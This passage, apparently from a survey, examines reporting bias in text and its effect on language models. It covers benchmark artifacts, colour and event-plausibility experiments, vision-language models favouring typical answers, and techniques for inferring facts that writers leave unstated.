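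Each question in WinoGrande, a 2019 test, is a sentence with a blank and two possible words to fill it. Its developers couldn't swap in new wrong answers, so they discarded whole questions that a simple classifier could answer, which reduced about 44,000 questions to about 12,000. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting items can create new cues. If a collector removes the false hypotheses that contain "no", the word will remain mostly in true and possible ones, where it becomes a sign that a hypothesis isn't false. Deletion can also remove useful knowledge, such as that a dog is an animal.

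Filtering doesn't restore variety, either. Parmar and colleagues found that 63 percent of WinoGrande's test items contain a phrase, such as "because the" or "so the", that was also common in the instructions. The test therefore covers a narrow range of sentences, although the phrase is an artifact only if it predicts the answer.

Expert review catches different faults. For MCScript2.0, four student assistants deleted 3,388 questions that were nonsensical or repeated others, and replaced 1,620 right answers and 2,977 wrong ones. Experts can also notice when two answers are both right. But as Feng and colleagues point out, nobody can see an artifact by reading items one at a time, because it is a pattern across many items. For example, a single ending that begins with "Karen" looks normal. Careful instructions, a partial-input test on an early batch, and expert review of the items that pass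 would each catch problems that the others miss.

### What these tests can still show

HellaSwag is still widely used, including in reports on recent open models such as OLMo 3. Chizhov and colleagues tested ten models with and without the text that the endings are supposed to complete. About 68 percent of the models' choices stayed the same when the researchers removed the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. The table gives accuracy for some of the models, calculated from the researchers' results. To determine a model's choice, the researchers either took the ending with the highest average probability per word or word fragment, or showed the model all four endings and asked it to choose.

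| Model | Method | With the text | Without the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Probability | 62% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Probability | 84% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Probability | 87% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Choice | 92% | 70% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Choice | 86% | 50% |

Guessing would score 25 percent, so the endings give away a great deal. The 68 percent figure somewhat overstates the problem because it includes cases where a model made the same mistake twice. For Llama 3.2 1B, these cases made up 26 of its 69 percentage points. The table also shows that the text helped every model, so the models didn't ignore it when they had it. OLMo gained 36 points from the text when choosing from a list.

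A standard partial-input test would train the models on HellaSwag endings without the text. These models had no such training, so the results show what a model can do with its general sense of which sentences look normal. A model trained on the endings might do even better.

High scores on HellaSwag no longer mean much. The audit found that 8 percent of the questions have more than one right answer and 1 percent have the wrong answer marked as best. A perfect reader who had to guess between two right answers on that 8 percent would score about 95 percent, roughly the same as people. Qwen 2.5 32B, a model from 2024, was within 3 points of that. The Story Cloze Test also leaves little room for improvement, since GPT-3 scored about 88 percent in 2020.

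Developers can get more reliable results from GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag that leaves out many of the faulty questions. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this subset and mentions a survey of 139 commonsense tests that found noisy labels and narrow coverage to be common, so many other tests need an audit too.

The older tests are still useful for comparing one model's results under different conditions. The gain in score from adding the story measures how much a model uses the story, though a model that already does well from the endings alone has less to gain. With MCScript2.0, a researcher could compare a model's answers with the target sentence hidden and then restored. A small difference on the questions that require script knowledge would mean the model can fill in most of what the writer might have left out. But many of these tests have been public for years,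 so a new model may have seen the questions and answers in training.

Researchers are also still developing ways to test whether a model relies on a cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines models that judge where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. It moves a cue within the record of the attempt but leaves the error in place, so any change in the model's verdict must come from the cue. The same approach would work for the Story Cloze Test. A researcher could rewrite the wrong ending "Karen hated her roommate" as "She hated her and decided to move out" and see whether the model changes its answer. The new ending is just as wrong, but it has the pronoun, the "and" and the infinitive of a typical right ending.

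## What language models learn from text that omits the obvious

A language model may do badly on a sound test because its training text was misleading. At each word in that text, training penalizes the model by −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word the writer used. Over many passages that are identical up to that point, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers chose each word, whether or not the resulting sentences are true.

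*The World of an Octopus* reports that "green banana" is 4.3 times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books. A model trained only on these two phrases would get its lowest average penalty, 0.70 bits, by giving green a probability of 81 percent. A model that gave yellow 90 percent, which is closer to what shoppers see, would have an average penalty of 2.73 bits. Training would push the second model's probabilities toward the first's, making them less accurate about real bananas.

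But a model's probabilities also depend on the preceding words. Writers put a color before a noun mainly when it is informative, whereas someone who writes "most bananas are" is making a general claim and will probably finish it with "yellow". A model trained on such text could therefore predict "green" before "bananas" and "yellow" after "most bananas are". Early models didn't always make this distinction. When Liu and colleagues gave RoBERTa, a model from 2019, the words "It is commonly known that most bananas have the color", it ranked green first.

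### Ways to learn an unstated fact

Some texts, such as picture books, dictionaries and crowdsourced collections of facts, exist partly to state the obvious. In a large enough corpus, even a fact that writers mention once in 10,000 opportunities will appear often enough for a model to learn it.

Some texts imply obvious facts without stating them. "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" makes sense only if crashes usually hurt people. Many people who have been blind from birth share color associations such as red with hot and blue with cold, probably because they learned them from language. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, found the same associations in word vectors, which come from text alone.

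Language is a worse guide to some other colors. *Event knowledge in large language models* cites evidence that blind people's beliefs about animal colors are consistent with the inadequate information sighted people give when talking about those colors.

A model can also generalize. It uses the same internal numbers to process every word, so what it learns about lemons affects its predictions about similar fruit. When the text omits a fruit's color, the model may predict it correctly or give it another fruit's color. Shwartz and Choi suspected that early models often made this mistake, because words like "green" and "yellow" appear in similar sentences even though an object is usually only one of them.

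In *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language*, Norlund, Hagström and Johansson (2021) ran an experiment that helps separate direct statements from the other routes. They took BERT, a language model from 2018, and trained it further on 4.7 million image captions, without the images. They trained a second copy on the same captions after removing the ones that contained both a color and one of the 109 objects in their test, such as a lemon, which were about 6 percent of the total. They then asked each copy for the objects' typical colors, using 13 wordings and giving 11 colors to choose from.

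| Extra training | Typical colors correct |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Captions, minus those with a test object and a color | 46% |
| All the captions | 72% |
| People | 94% |

Always choosing the most common color would score 23 percent, so BERT began with almost no usable knowledge of this kind. Direct statements mattered, since removing 6 percent of the captions lowered the score by 26 points. But the second copy gained 21 points without training on any caption that paired a test object with one of the 11 color words. Some of this gain may not reflect new knowledge about objects. The filter would have missed words such as "golden", and training on short, descriptive sentences may have made BERT better at answering the question.

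An ideal test of reporting bias would train the same model on corpora that differ only in what writers leave out. This experiment comes close, but it removed "green banana" along with "yellow banana", so it shows what a model learns from text that doesn't mention color. To test what a model learns from text that mentions the exceptions too often, a researcher would have to remove statements of the typical color at the rate writers omit them and leave the exceptions in.

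Zhang and colleagues also trained a BERT model from scratch on captions instead of BERT's usual text. The new model's color predictions were closer to people's ratings, but captions differ from other text in subject and style as well as in what they omit. The experiment that varied the spatial language in the training captions for 24 CLIP models is closer to the ideal design, but CLIP models don't learn by predicting text. None of these experiments isolates the effect of writers' choices on a text-trained model.

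### Breathing, dying and turning on a faucet

The first studies tested whether models improved on simple text counts. In 2020, Shwartz and Choi tested the older models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used US statistics to estimate how often a person does or experiences various things in a lifetime, from blinking to being murdered. They compared these estimates with counts of web phrases and with the probabilities the models gave each verb in sentences such as "The person is ___".

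They measured the distance from reality with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical and has no upper limit. The web counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77, so all three models were further from reality than the counts. The models' estimates were better than the counts for some common actions, including blinking and eating, but worse for breathing and thinking. The models exaggerated how often people die even more than the counts did. BERT's three most likely words after "The person" were "wins", "died" and "dies", and Shwartz and Choi suggest that BERT learned to predict deaths from Wikipedia's many articles about historical figures.

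The experiment shows that the probabilities models give to words in sentences like "the person is breathing" are a bad estimate of how often things happen. Hardly anyone writes that sentence outside first aid instructions, so a model that predicts text well should give "breathing" a low probability there. The researchers never asked the models how often people breathe, so the models may have contained better information that the experiment missed.

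Shwartz and Choi also had models continue short descriptions of events. After a man turned on a faucet, GPT produced "the water started running in a steady stream". The largest GPT-2 model produced three continuations, using different methods of choosing words: water flowed in two, and in the third "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere". When the models had to choose between two outcomes from the COPA test, the best scored 61 percent, compared with 55 percent for always giving the more common answer.

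The researchers then tried to draw on implied knowledge by having the models score sentences in which an expected outcome surprisingly failed to happen. They reasoned that a model would rate such a sentence as natural only if the outcome was normal. The method usually lowered the scores. For example, a model favored a sentence in which a cook runs out of onions and, surprisingly, his eyes don't water. It had connected onions with watering eyes but ignored "not". The models couldn't handle negation well enough to learn from what writers imply about the usual course of events.

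### Color and the size of the model

Color is a better test because models can be compared with human ratings of the same objects. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) tested 14 text-only models on 521 objects. For objects with one typical color, such as carrots, choosing the color mentioned most often with the object in Google Books was right 44 percent of the time. The best RoBERTa model scored 43 percent and the best GPT-2 model scored 40 percent, even though the researchers tried several wordings and kept the best result for each object. The models' color predictions also matched the text more closely than they matched the human ratings.

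A year later, Zhang and colleagues extended the test to shape, material, relative size and which things appear together. They concluded that making a model larger didn't help and that the data was what mattered. But their evidence on size is weak. They compared BERT-base with BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). After they tuned the questions for each model, BERT-large did better on shape (78 versus 76 percent) and material (53 versus 45 percent). It did much worse on color (30 versus 47 percent), but its color results are identical to those from before the tuning. Either the tuning had no effect there or the published table repeats the earlier figures by mistake.

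Liu and colleagues tested much larger models in 2022 and reached the opposite conclusion. They worded every prompt the same way, as in "It is known that most carrots have the color ___", and tested it both alone and after five worked examples. The table gives the results for objects with one typical color. The GPT-3 model sizes are outside estimates.

| Model | Parameters | No examples | Five examples |
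|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 31% | 32% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 40% | 54% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 71% | 82% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 35% | 53% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 44% | 73% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 53% | 81% |
| Counts from Google's books | – | 44% | – |

The two papers' conclusions conflict more than their results do. Both of Zhang's BERT models had fewer than half a billion parameters, and GPT-3 showed little sign of beating the counts until it was well beyond that size. Someone who had tested only the two smallest GPT-3 models would also have concluded that increasing scale would not solve the problem.

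The prompt mattered almost as much. Without examples, the middle PaLM model did no better than the counts. With five examples, the same model scored 73 percent, so the first result doesn't show that it had simply absorbed the bias in its training text. The examples presumably made clear that the question was about typical colors. Rewording the prompt without adding examples also raised GPT-3 Davinci's score on the full set of objects from 56 to 62 percent.

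Zhang and colleagues found even larger effects when they replaced their handwritten questions with strings of numbers that a program had tuned to produce correct answers. BERT-base rose from 12 to 47 percent on color and from 7 to 76 percent on shape. The program tuned the numbers on other items from the same dataset, so part of the gain may come from learning which answers were common.

The third difference is the kind of fact. The typical color of a carrot is a single word from a short list, and some texts mention it. Kamath and colleagues found no benefit from scale when vision-language models judged position or time, so the gains on color don't show that larger models will learn every kind of unstated fact.

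It is also unclear how the large models got the colors right. As PaLM grew, the correlation between its answers and people's ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while the correlation with the counts from books fell from 0.62 to 0.60. That suggests it was doing more than copying which color came before which noun, but those counts cover only phrases of two or three words. Liu and colleagues point out that the larger models may have been better at remembering longer passages that state the typical color, or at learning that "most" signals a general claim. In either case, the model would have learned the color from writers who stated it, without needing to infer it from text that leaves it out.

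Researchers have moved on to harder questions, at least for color. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (2026) looks at shades across the full color range instead of 11 basic terms, and at both abstract and concrete words.

### Unlikely and impossible events

Events are harder to test than colors because nobody has data on how often particular events happen. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022, later updated) avoids the problem by using pairs of sentences in which one is clearly more plausible. Some pairs compare a possible event with an impossible one, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Others compare a likely event with an unlikely one, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". A model was correct if it gave the more plausible sentence a higher probability.

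Five models, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT, averaged 96 percent correct on the first kind of pair and 78 percent on the second. People's ratings put 100 percent of the first kind and 95 percent of the second in the right order. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but MPT, the largest, reached only 84 percent.

The paper suggests that reporting bias may explain the gap. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't count how often the events appear in the training text. The explanation seems wrong for some of the errors. Three of the five models gave a higher probability to "The child scolded the principal" than to "The principal scolded the child", and children are unlikely to scold principals more often than the reverse in print.

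Another explanation is that impossible events are easier to detect from language alone. The subject of "bought" is nearly always a person or an organization, so a model can use that pattern to reject the laptop as the buyer, but no similar pattern rules out the boy as a tutor.

The probabilities also depended on the choice of words as much as on the event. People's ratings of paraphrases such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer" had a correlation of 0.90, while the correlation for the models was between 0.27 and 0.56. A plausible sentence with rare words can therefore get a lower probability than an absurd one with common words. For this reason, the researchers compared sentences in closely matched pairs, and ranking unrelated sentences by probability would be a poor test of what a model has learned about the world.

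*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the high scores for impossible events. It tested 35 models in English and Mandarin, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. In the hardest comparison, the possible sentence ended with a word unrelated to the topic and the impossible one ended with a related word. One pair was "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the same sentence ending in "brake". Every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and smaller models often did better than larger ones.

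Some of the endings are ambiguous because "by" can also mean "next to", and a driver could find a ticket by the brake. But that can't explain a preference for a cure "discovered by the medication" over one "discovered by the guest". That preference may partly reflect word association, since the models assign probabilities to text and "medication" is a likely word in any sentence about a disease. The models tested had no instruction training, so the results don't show how a current chatbot would answer if asked whether a brake can write a parking ticket.

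Reporting bias in the usual sense can't have caused these errors. Hardly anyone writes about explorers or brakes handing out parking tickets, so the models had no misleading counts to learn from. When an event is missing from text, the models seem to rely on whether its words belong to the same topic. Larger models may do this more, even though they are better at learning facts that some writers do state. That would explain why size helped in the color test but not in this one.

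### Probabilities and answers

The probability a language model gives a sentence estimates how likely someone is to write it. Asking the model whether the sentence is plausible is a different test and can give a different result. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) compared the two tests using many of the same sentence pairs. They tested three seven-billion-parameter models (Mistral, Falcon and MPT) before and after instruction training, in which a model learns from examples of requests and suitable responses. The table gives Mistral's results for likely and unlikely events.

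| Test | Before instruction training | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the two sentences' probabilities | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| Ask which of the two is more plausible | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Ask for a rating of each from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% | 50% |
| Ask whether each is plausible, yes or no | 14% | 46% | 25% |

Instruction training improved Mistral's answers but made its probabilities a worse guide to plausibility. The other two models did no better than guessing on any of the questions, although their probabilities ranked 71 to 79 percent of the same pairs correctly. They had evidently learned something about which events are likely, but couldn't use it to answer. A wrong answer from a small model is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't learned which events are likely. After instruction training, Mistral's scores ranged from 46 to 84 percent depending on the test.

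These models date from 2023, and newer ones handle direct questions much better, but the distinction still matters for anyone who uses a model to write. A question gives people a reason to state the obvious. Similarly, adults named a typical tool far more often when naming it was the only way to tell two pictures apart. Someone who asks what diners do after a meal will hear that they pay, so question-and-answer text, which instruction training adds, should have a high mention rate for such facts.

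If this is right, a model could correctly answer that diners pay but still write a restaurant story that never mentions the bill. The omission would show only that the model had learned how people tell stories. Researchers should therefore use direct questions to test what it has learned about restaurants, though they would still have to read its stories to find out what those contain.

### When the typical answer is wrong

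Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* that models overlooked exceptions, though reporting bias might lead one to expect models to overrate them. The researchers edited pictures of familiar things, giving a chicken a third leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

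The models answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. On the edited ones, they averaged 17 percent correct, and 76 percent of their answers were the number that would normally be right. For animals with an extra leg, they were right 2 percent of the time. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later in 2025, made similar mistakes. People with limited time scored between about 45 and 96 percent.

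The models apparently recognized the subject of a picture and then gave the answer that usually goes with it. Poor image processing doesn't seem to be the main cause of their errors. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image-processing component, and it could tell whether an animal had an extra leg about 95 percent of the time. Removing the background raised the models' average score to 38 percent, while adding the subject's name, such as "Adidas", to the picture lowered it by two to six points. Telling the models to check their answers made little difference.

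Using a larger model didn't fix this either. In the Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL families, the larger versions tended to do worse and gave the typical answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones. A model that has learned more about what is normal may be more likely to rely on that knowledge when it shouldn't.

These results count against the idea that a model trained on text will usually mistake exceptions for the rule. They are compatible with reporting bias, however, because exceptions get more mentions than the typical case only under certain conditions. In the formula from earlier, this requires

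m(exception) / m(typical) > p(typical) / p(exception)

Suppose one chicken in 100,000 has three legs, and writers always mention the extra leg. If they mention the legs of only one normal chicken in a thousand, the text will contain about 100 two-legged chickens for every three-legged one. Reporting bias shrinks the ratio from 100,000 to 100, but a model that learned from these counts would still predict two legs. Green bananas are far more common than three-legged chickens. If a tenth of all bananas were green and the rest yellow, writers would have to mention green only nine times as readily as yellow to make the counts equal. The counts from Google's books would then imply that writers mention green about 39 times as readily.

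The two kinds of test also measure different things. The usual color of bananas is a fact about bananas in general, whereas the number of legs in a picture is a fact about one animal, which the model can check in the picture. A model can have an accurate idea of what is typical and still give it too much weight when answering a question about a particular picture.

What captions omit may make this worse. People seldom mention the number of legs when they describe a photo of a chicken, because it is obvious, so models get little training in checking it. Vo and colleagues found that two models trained specifically to count averaged 36 percent and gave the typical answer less than half as often as the five leading models. This fits the explanation, but training in counting could help for other reasons.

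Another of their tests shows that knowledge from text can't explain all the errors. The researchers drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, then changed one cell. The models had never seen these grids, yet they counted the marks in the changed cell correctly only 22 percent of the time, and 43 percent of their answers were the number that would have fitted the pattern. Part of the problem is therefore a general tendency to continue patterns, whether they come from the training data or from the picture itself.

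All five models would have had perfect scores if they had been tested only on the unedited pictures, so a test of a model's common sense needs questions about exceptions as well as typical cases.

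## Recovering facts that writers left unstated

People using an existing corpus can't change the instructions its writers received, but they can try to infer what the writers left unstated. Researchers have looked for sentences that take obvious facts for granted, used scripts to fill gaps in stories, and modeled what writers omit to correct for the omissions. Some now use language models to add the missing material to the training text.

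### Sentences that take facts for granted

After showing that counts mislead, Gordon and Van Durme listed kinds of sentence that reveal what is normal without stating it.

| Sentence | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "Both my legs hurt." | People normally have two legs |
| "I hadn't slept in days." | People normally sleep at least once a day |
| "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break." | A dropped glass often breaks |
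| "The tree had no branches." | Trees usually have branches |
| "Molly handed me a blue pencil." | Pencils aren't always blue |

The sentence about legs contains a presupposition, which is something the speaker expects the listener to accept already. The "but" in the sentence about the glass marks an expectation that was not met. The sentence about the tree is an implicit denial, because a missing branch is worth mentioning only if trees usually have branches. Reporting bias makes such sentences useful, since people like to report exceptions and an exception often reveals the rule. It doesn't always do so fully, as the sentence about the pencil suggests that blue is unusual but not that yellow is normal.

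Gordon and Schubert (2011) automated part of this in *Discovering Commonsense Entailment Rules Implicit in Sentences*. Their program analyzes the grammar of each sentence and searches for eight handwritten patterns built around phrases such as "but didn't" and "hoping to". It removes incidental details, replaces names with general words such as "a person", and rewrites the result as an if-then rule. If the sentence describes a disappointed expectation, the program also adds or removes "not". For example, it turns a sentence about a ship that ran out its big guns but did not fire into the rule that if a ship runs out its guns, it may fire.

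Adding or removing "not" is a mistake when "but" only contrasts something good with something bad. "He is very clever but eccentric" doesn't mean that clever men are rarely eccentric. The program therefore looks up whether each word is positive or negative, and doesn't add or remove "not" if the two differ. A harder problem is that the rules reflect what writers expect, which may be a prejudice. From "She was poor but proud", the program derived the rule that a poor woman may not be proud.

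Two judges rated 100 rules drawn from weblog stories on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Their averages were 1.84 and 2.45, and their ratings correlated at only 0.55. Both liked the rule that a person who texts a man may get a reply. A typical failure was the rule that a girl who sits down in a common room may hope to avoid pointless conversations, which generalizes from one girl's reason. Counting how often a rule recurs can't filter out such mistakes, because the same pair of clauses hardly ever occurs twice.

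The rules also produce only claims that something "may" be so, which are too weak for most reasoning. Gordon's *Inferential Commonsense Knowledge from Text* describes a later system, Lore, that strengthens some of these claims. Lore first uses a mention of a "branch of an elm tree" to infer that an elm may have a branch. It then applies a rule about parts of plants to conclude that all or most elms have one. A similar rule covers animals and their body parts. Lore discards claims that it finds very rarely. If the claim that a person may have a spleen passes that cutoff, Lore concludes that nearly everyone has one, even though writers mention spleens far less often than eyes. However, someone has to write these rules and list exceptions such as leaves, which trees can lose. Gordon and Van Durme note that claims about possessions remain subject to reporting bias, because no such rule covers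 what people own.

### Size and weight from verbs

Verbs also imply unstated facts. People rarely write that a house is bigger than a person, but "Tyler entered his house" implies it. Forbes and Choi (2017) used such clues in *VERB PHYSICS* to compare objects by size, weight, strength, rigidity and speed.

The researchers began with 3,656 pairs of objects and 100 common action verbs, which gave 813 patterns such as "x threw y". Crowd workers judged which side of each pattern or pair was usually bigger, heavier and so on. The researchers gave the program a small share of these answers and kept the rest for tuning and testing.

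The program treats each pattern and each pair as an unknown whose value can be greater, smaller or about equal. It links a pair to a pattern when the two occur together unusually often in a large collection of phrases from English books. It can also link similar verbs, similar objects, and related properties such as size and weight. The program then passes probabilities along the links until it has an estimate for every unknown.

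Each link favors agreement, with a weight of 0.7 for the same value, 0.2 for the opposite one and 0.1 for "about equal". Suppose a person is known with certainty to be bigger than a basketball, and the books mention people throwing basketballs. That link alone gives a 70 percent probability that the thrower is bigger than the thing thrown. A second certain pair, such as a person and a stone, raises the probability to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 91 percent. The program can then apply what it has learned about throwing to a pair that nobody has labeled, such as a person and a frisbee.

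The table gives the percentage of test items answered correctly. In every row except the first, the program had answers for 5 percent of the kind of item being tested, either pairs or patterns. The two versions of the network also had answers for some items of the other kind.

| Method | Patterns: size | Patterns: all five properties | Pairs: size | Pairs: all five properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
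| Most common answer | 35 | 44 | 51 | 51 |
| Word vectors only | 55 | 66 | 71 | 66 |
| Network, 5% of the other kind | 55 | 65 | 68 | 66 |
| Network, 20% of the other kind | 74 | 75 | 75 | 70 |

With few human answers, the network did no better than a simple classifier that used word vectors. It did better only with four times as many answers of the other kind, so the improvement depended on extra human work as well as on the text.

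The method typically fails when a verb implies different things in different situations. People stop a fly with a jar, which is heavier than the fly, but they stop a car with a brake, which is lighter than the car. Similarly, a person who catches a runner is faster than the runner, but a person who catches a baseball is slower than the ball. The method also works only for properties that affect what people can do with things, so it can't recover the fact that bananas are yellow, which no ordinary verb implies.

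### Books for small children

Picture books are written for real children, unlike InScript's stories, whose writers only imagined a child reader. *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* (2022) tested whether such books state obvious facts more often. The researchers collected 496 books for children aged one to six and searched them for 4,245 properties from the norms by Devereux and colleagues, such as alligators being green.

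The books contained about 3.1 of these statements per 100 sentences, compared with 1.0 in a sample of general web pages. Per word, the difference was fivefold. Books for readers of about 12 to 14 had no more of them than the web did, so the higher rate seems to come from writing for readers who are still learning very basic facts. But the search covered only properties that adults had thought to list, so it doesn't show that picture books mention things adults leave out, such as that turtles eat.

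There is also very little such text. The books average 659 words each, and the collection has about 330,000 words and roughly 840 matching statements, far fewer than the properties on the list. The researchers therefore used the books to give BERT extra training. When BERT then filled in a blank in a statement of a property, the right word was among its top ten guesses 31.7 percent of the time, up from 25.9 percent before the training. Extra training on general web pages instead lowered the figure slightly, to 25.1 percent. However, training on the children's books made BERT slightly worse on sentences from ConceptNet.

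Picture books have their own distortions. When prompted for what bears do, the original BERT's top prediction was "Club". After training on the books, its predictions included "bite", "eat" and "walk", but also "sing" and "dance".

### Filling gaps from a script

A script of the activity is the natural source for steps that a story leaves out. A program has to identify which of the script's steps the story mentions and then decide which of the others took place.

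In *Aligning Script Events with Narrative Texts*, Ostermann, Roth and colleagues (2017) worked on the first task by matching InScript's stories to DeScript's lists for the same activities. They told their program which activity each story was about. One classifier picked out the verbs that described a step in the activity. Another, trained only on the lists, assigned an event type to each of these verbs, using the meanings of the verb and its nouns and the usual order of steps.

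The first classifier found 82 percent of the relevant verbs, and 63 percent of the verbs it picked were relevant. Together, the two classifiers correctly labeled 51 percent of the mentioned steps (recall), and 46 percent of the labels they assigned were right (precision). Many errors arose because people write lists and stories differently. The few list entries for picking out a tree at the shop all used "choose", while storytellers usually used other words, such as "pick" or "decide". The order of steps helped only a little because some steps can happen in either order, such as greasing the pan and heating the oven.

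An alignment that misses half the steps a story mentions will wrongly count those steps as omitted. This does little harm if the goal is to reconstruct what happened, because the program will fill those steps in anyway, but it would make an estimate of mention rates much too low. Current language models can probably do the alignment much better, since they can already mark which events from a fixed list a narrator mentions.

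Purdy and Riedl (2016), in *Reading Between the Lines*, took on the second task, using the event graphs that Scheherazade learns from crowdsourced stories. Their program matches each sentence to the most similar event in the graph. For each pair of matched events, it lists everything that could have happened between them and estimates how likely each event is:

- An event that must come before the later of the two is certain, unless the graph offers an alternative to it.
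- An event with no fixed order relative to the earlier one is very likely.
- The remaining events become less likely the further they are from the earlier one in the graph.

Finally, the program removes any event that the graph treats as incompatible with something in the story.

To test the method, Purdy and Riedl generated 2,000 stories from graphs of a restaurant visit and a simplified bank robbery, and deleted events at random. They compared the program's estimate for each deleted event with the share of all possible matching stories that contained it. The estimate fell in the correct probability range, out of four, 74 percent of the time for the restaurant and 70 percent for the robbery, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The method took about 1 percent of the time needed to generate every story. Generating every story wasn't practical for the full robbery graph, which allows more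 than 30 million.

These scores measure agreement with the graph, not with real restaurant visits. The comparison treats every permitted order of events as an equally likely story, so an optional event that fits in many places looks more common than one that fits in only a single place. The test also skipped matching sentences to events, a step that gave Ostermann and colleagues so much trouble.

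The graph also reflects the storytellers' habits. In Li's graph of a movie date, meeting at the theater and going home are incompatible, so if John and Sally met at the theater, this method would rule out that they went home. The method also fills gaps only between events that the story mentions, so it can't add what happened after the last one.

### Dividing by the mention rate

If the mention rates are known, correcting the counts is simple. In an invented example, 90 percent of bananas are yellow and 10 percent are green. Writers mention the color of 5 percent of the yellow ones and 60 percent of the green ones. For 1,000 bananas, the text contains 45 mentions of yellow and 60 of green, so the raw counts make 57 percent of bananas green. The correction divides each count, c(x), by its mention rate and then converts the results to shares:

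estimated p(x) = [c(x) / m(x)] / Σ [c(y) / m(y)]

The sum covers all the colors. Here, 45 / 0.05 is 900 and 60 / 0.60 is 100, which restores the true share of 90 percent yellow. If the researcher wrongly takes yellow's mention rate to be 10 percent, the first figure falls to 450 and the estimate to 450 / 550, or 82 percent. Even with a rate that is off by a factor of two, the estimate is far closer to the true share than the 43 percent that the raw counts give.

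A low mention rate also magnifies chance variation, because each mention of yellow stands for 20 bananas. Another sample of the same size could easily have 32 or 58 mentions instead of 45, which would put the estimate at 86 or 92 percent. If writers mentioned yellow only once in 1,000 opportunities, there would be a 41 percent chance of no mentions, and the estimate would then be zero whatever rate was used to correct it.

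The rates are hard to find because the counts alone fit many combinations of frequency and mention rate, as with the figures for being late and on time. The ratio of 45 to 60 would also arise if 43 percent of bananas were yellow and writers mentioned both colors at the same rate. More text of the same kind would make the estimate of that ratio more precise, but it would not show which combination is right.

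The researcher therefore needs outside evidence, such as labeled photographs, or an assumption about how writers choose what to mention. Using rates measured on other data is risky because they vary so much with the task, as the experiments with tools showed. For example, rates measured on captions could be badly wrong for novels.

Even a correct theory of writers may not be enough to recover real frequencies from what they mention. In the rational speech act model with α at 1, a more common weapon always gets more mentions, so someone who knows the effort of naming a weapon could work out its real frequency from the mentions. With α at 5, a knife used in 90 percent of stabbings and another weapon used in 1 percent would both get about ten mentions per 1,000 stabbings, so the count alone couldn't distinguish them.

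### Learning from what writers leave out

In *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions*, Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues (2011) assume that news writers omit facts readers can infer, but state facts when readers would otherwise infer something false. For example, a report calls a man "an Egyptian-born Canadian" because readers would otherwise think he was Egyptian.

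Their program expresses this as rules about facts and mentions. If P is "born in Egypt" and Q is "citizen of Egypt", the main ones are:

- fact P ⇒ fact Q
- mention P and fact Q ⇒ no mention of Q
- mention P and citizen of another country ⇒ mention that country

Other rules say that writers tend to mention facts and that what they mention is true. Each rule has a weight, w, and a rule can have exceptions. The probability of a possible state of affairs, ω, depends on which rules it satisfies:

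P(ω) ∝ exp(Σ w of each rule that ω satisfies)

Suppose a writer reports only that a man was born in Egypt. The first rule has an invented weight of 1 and the third an invented weight of 2. Both rules hold if he is Egyptian, and he breaks both if he is a citizen of another country. The odds that he is Egyptian are therefore e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, a probability of 95 percent. Without the third rule, which takes account of what the writer left unsaid, the odds would be e to 1, a probability of 73 percent.

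The program learns the weights by expectation-maximization, a method for incomplete data. It estimates the missing facts using the current weights, adjusts the weights to fit those estimates, and repeats. Sorower and colleagues first tried this on artificial reports of football games. Even when trained only on incomplete reports, the program fully reconstructed 41 percent of the games in equally incomplete reports and got 85 percent of the individual facts right, but it also learned that the home team always wins.

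On 55 games from real news stories, the program recovered everything the correct rules could have recovered. A version that assumed writers omit facts at random recovered half. This was a favorable case because one team's win means the other team lost.

The results for hijacked ships are less convincing. Of 41 news stories, 25 gave only the country of the ship's owner or only the country whose flag it flew. The other 16 gave both, and the countries differed in 14 of them. This fits the assumption that writers mention both countries when they differ. The program therefore gave a probability of 1.000 that the missing country was the same as the one mentioned, while the version that assumed random omission gave about 0.5. But the paper describes no check against ship registers, and a reporter who didn't know the ship's flag would also have left it out. This approach typically fails when writers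 omit a fact because they don't know it or aren't interested in it, and the program treats the omission as a sign that everything was normal.

It is also hard to extend, because the program's running time grows exponentially with the number of related kinds of fact. Sorower and colleagues say that describing hijackings properly would take more than ten such kinds.

Photographs provide the outside evidence that text lacks. The two-part classifier by Misra and colleagues calculates the probability, h, that a person mentions something in a photograph, I:

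h(y | I) = Σ r(y | z, I) × v(z | I)

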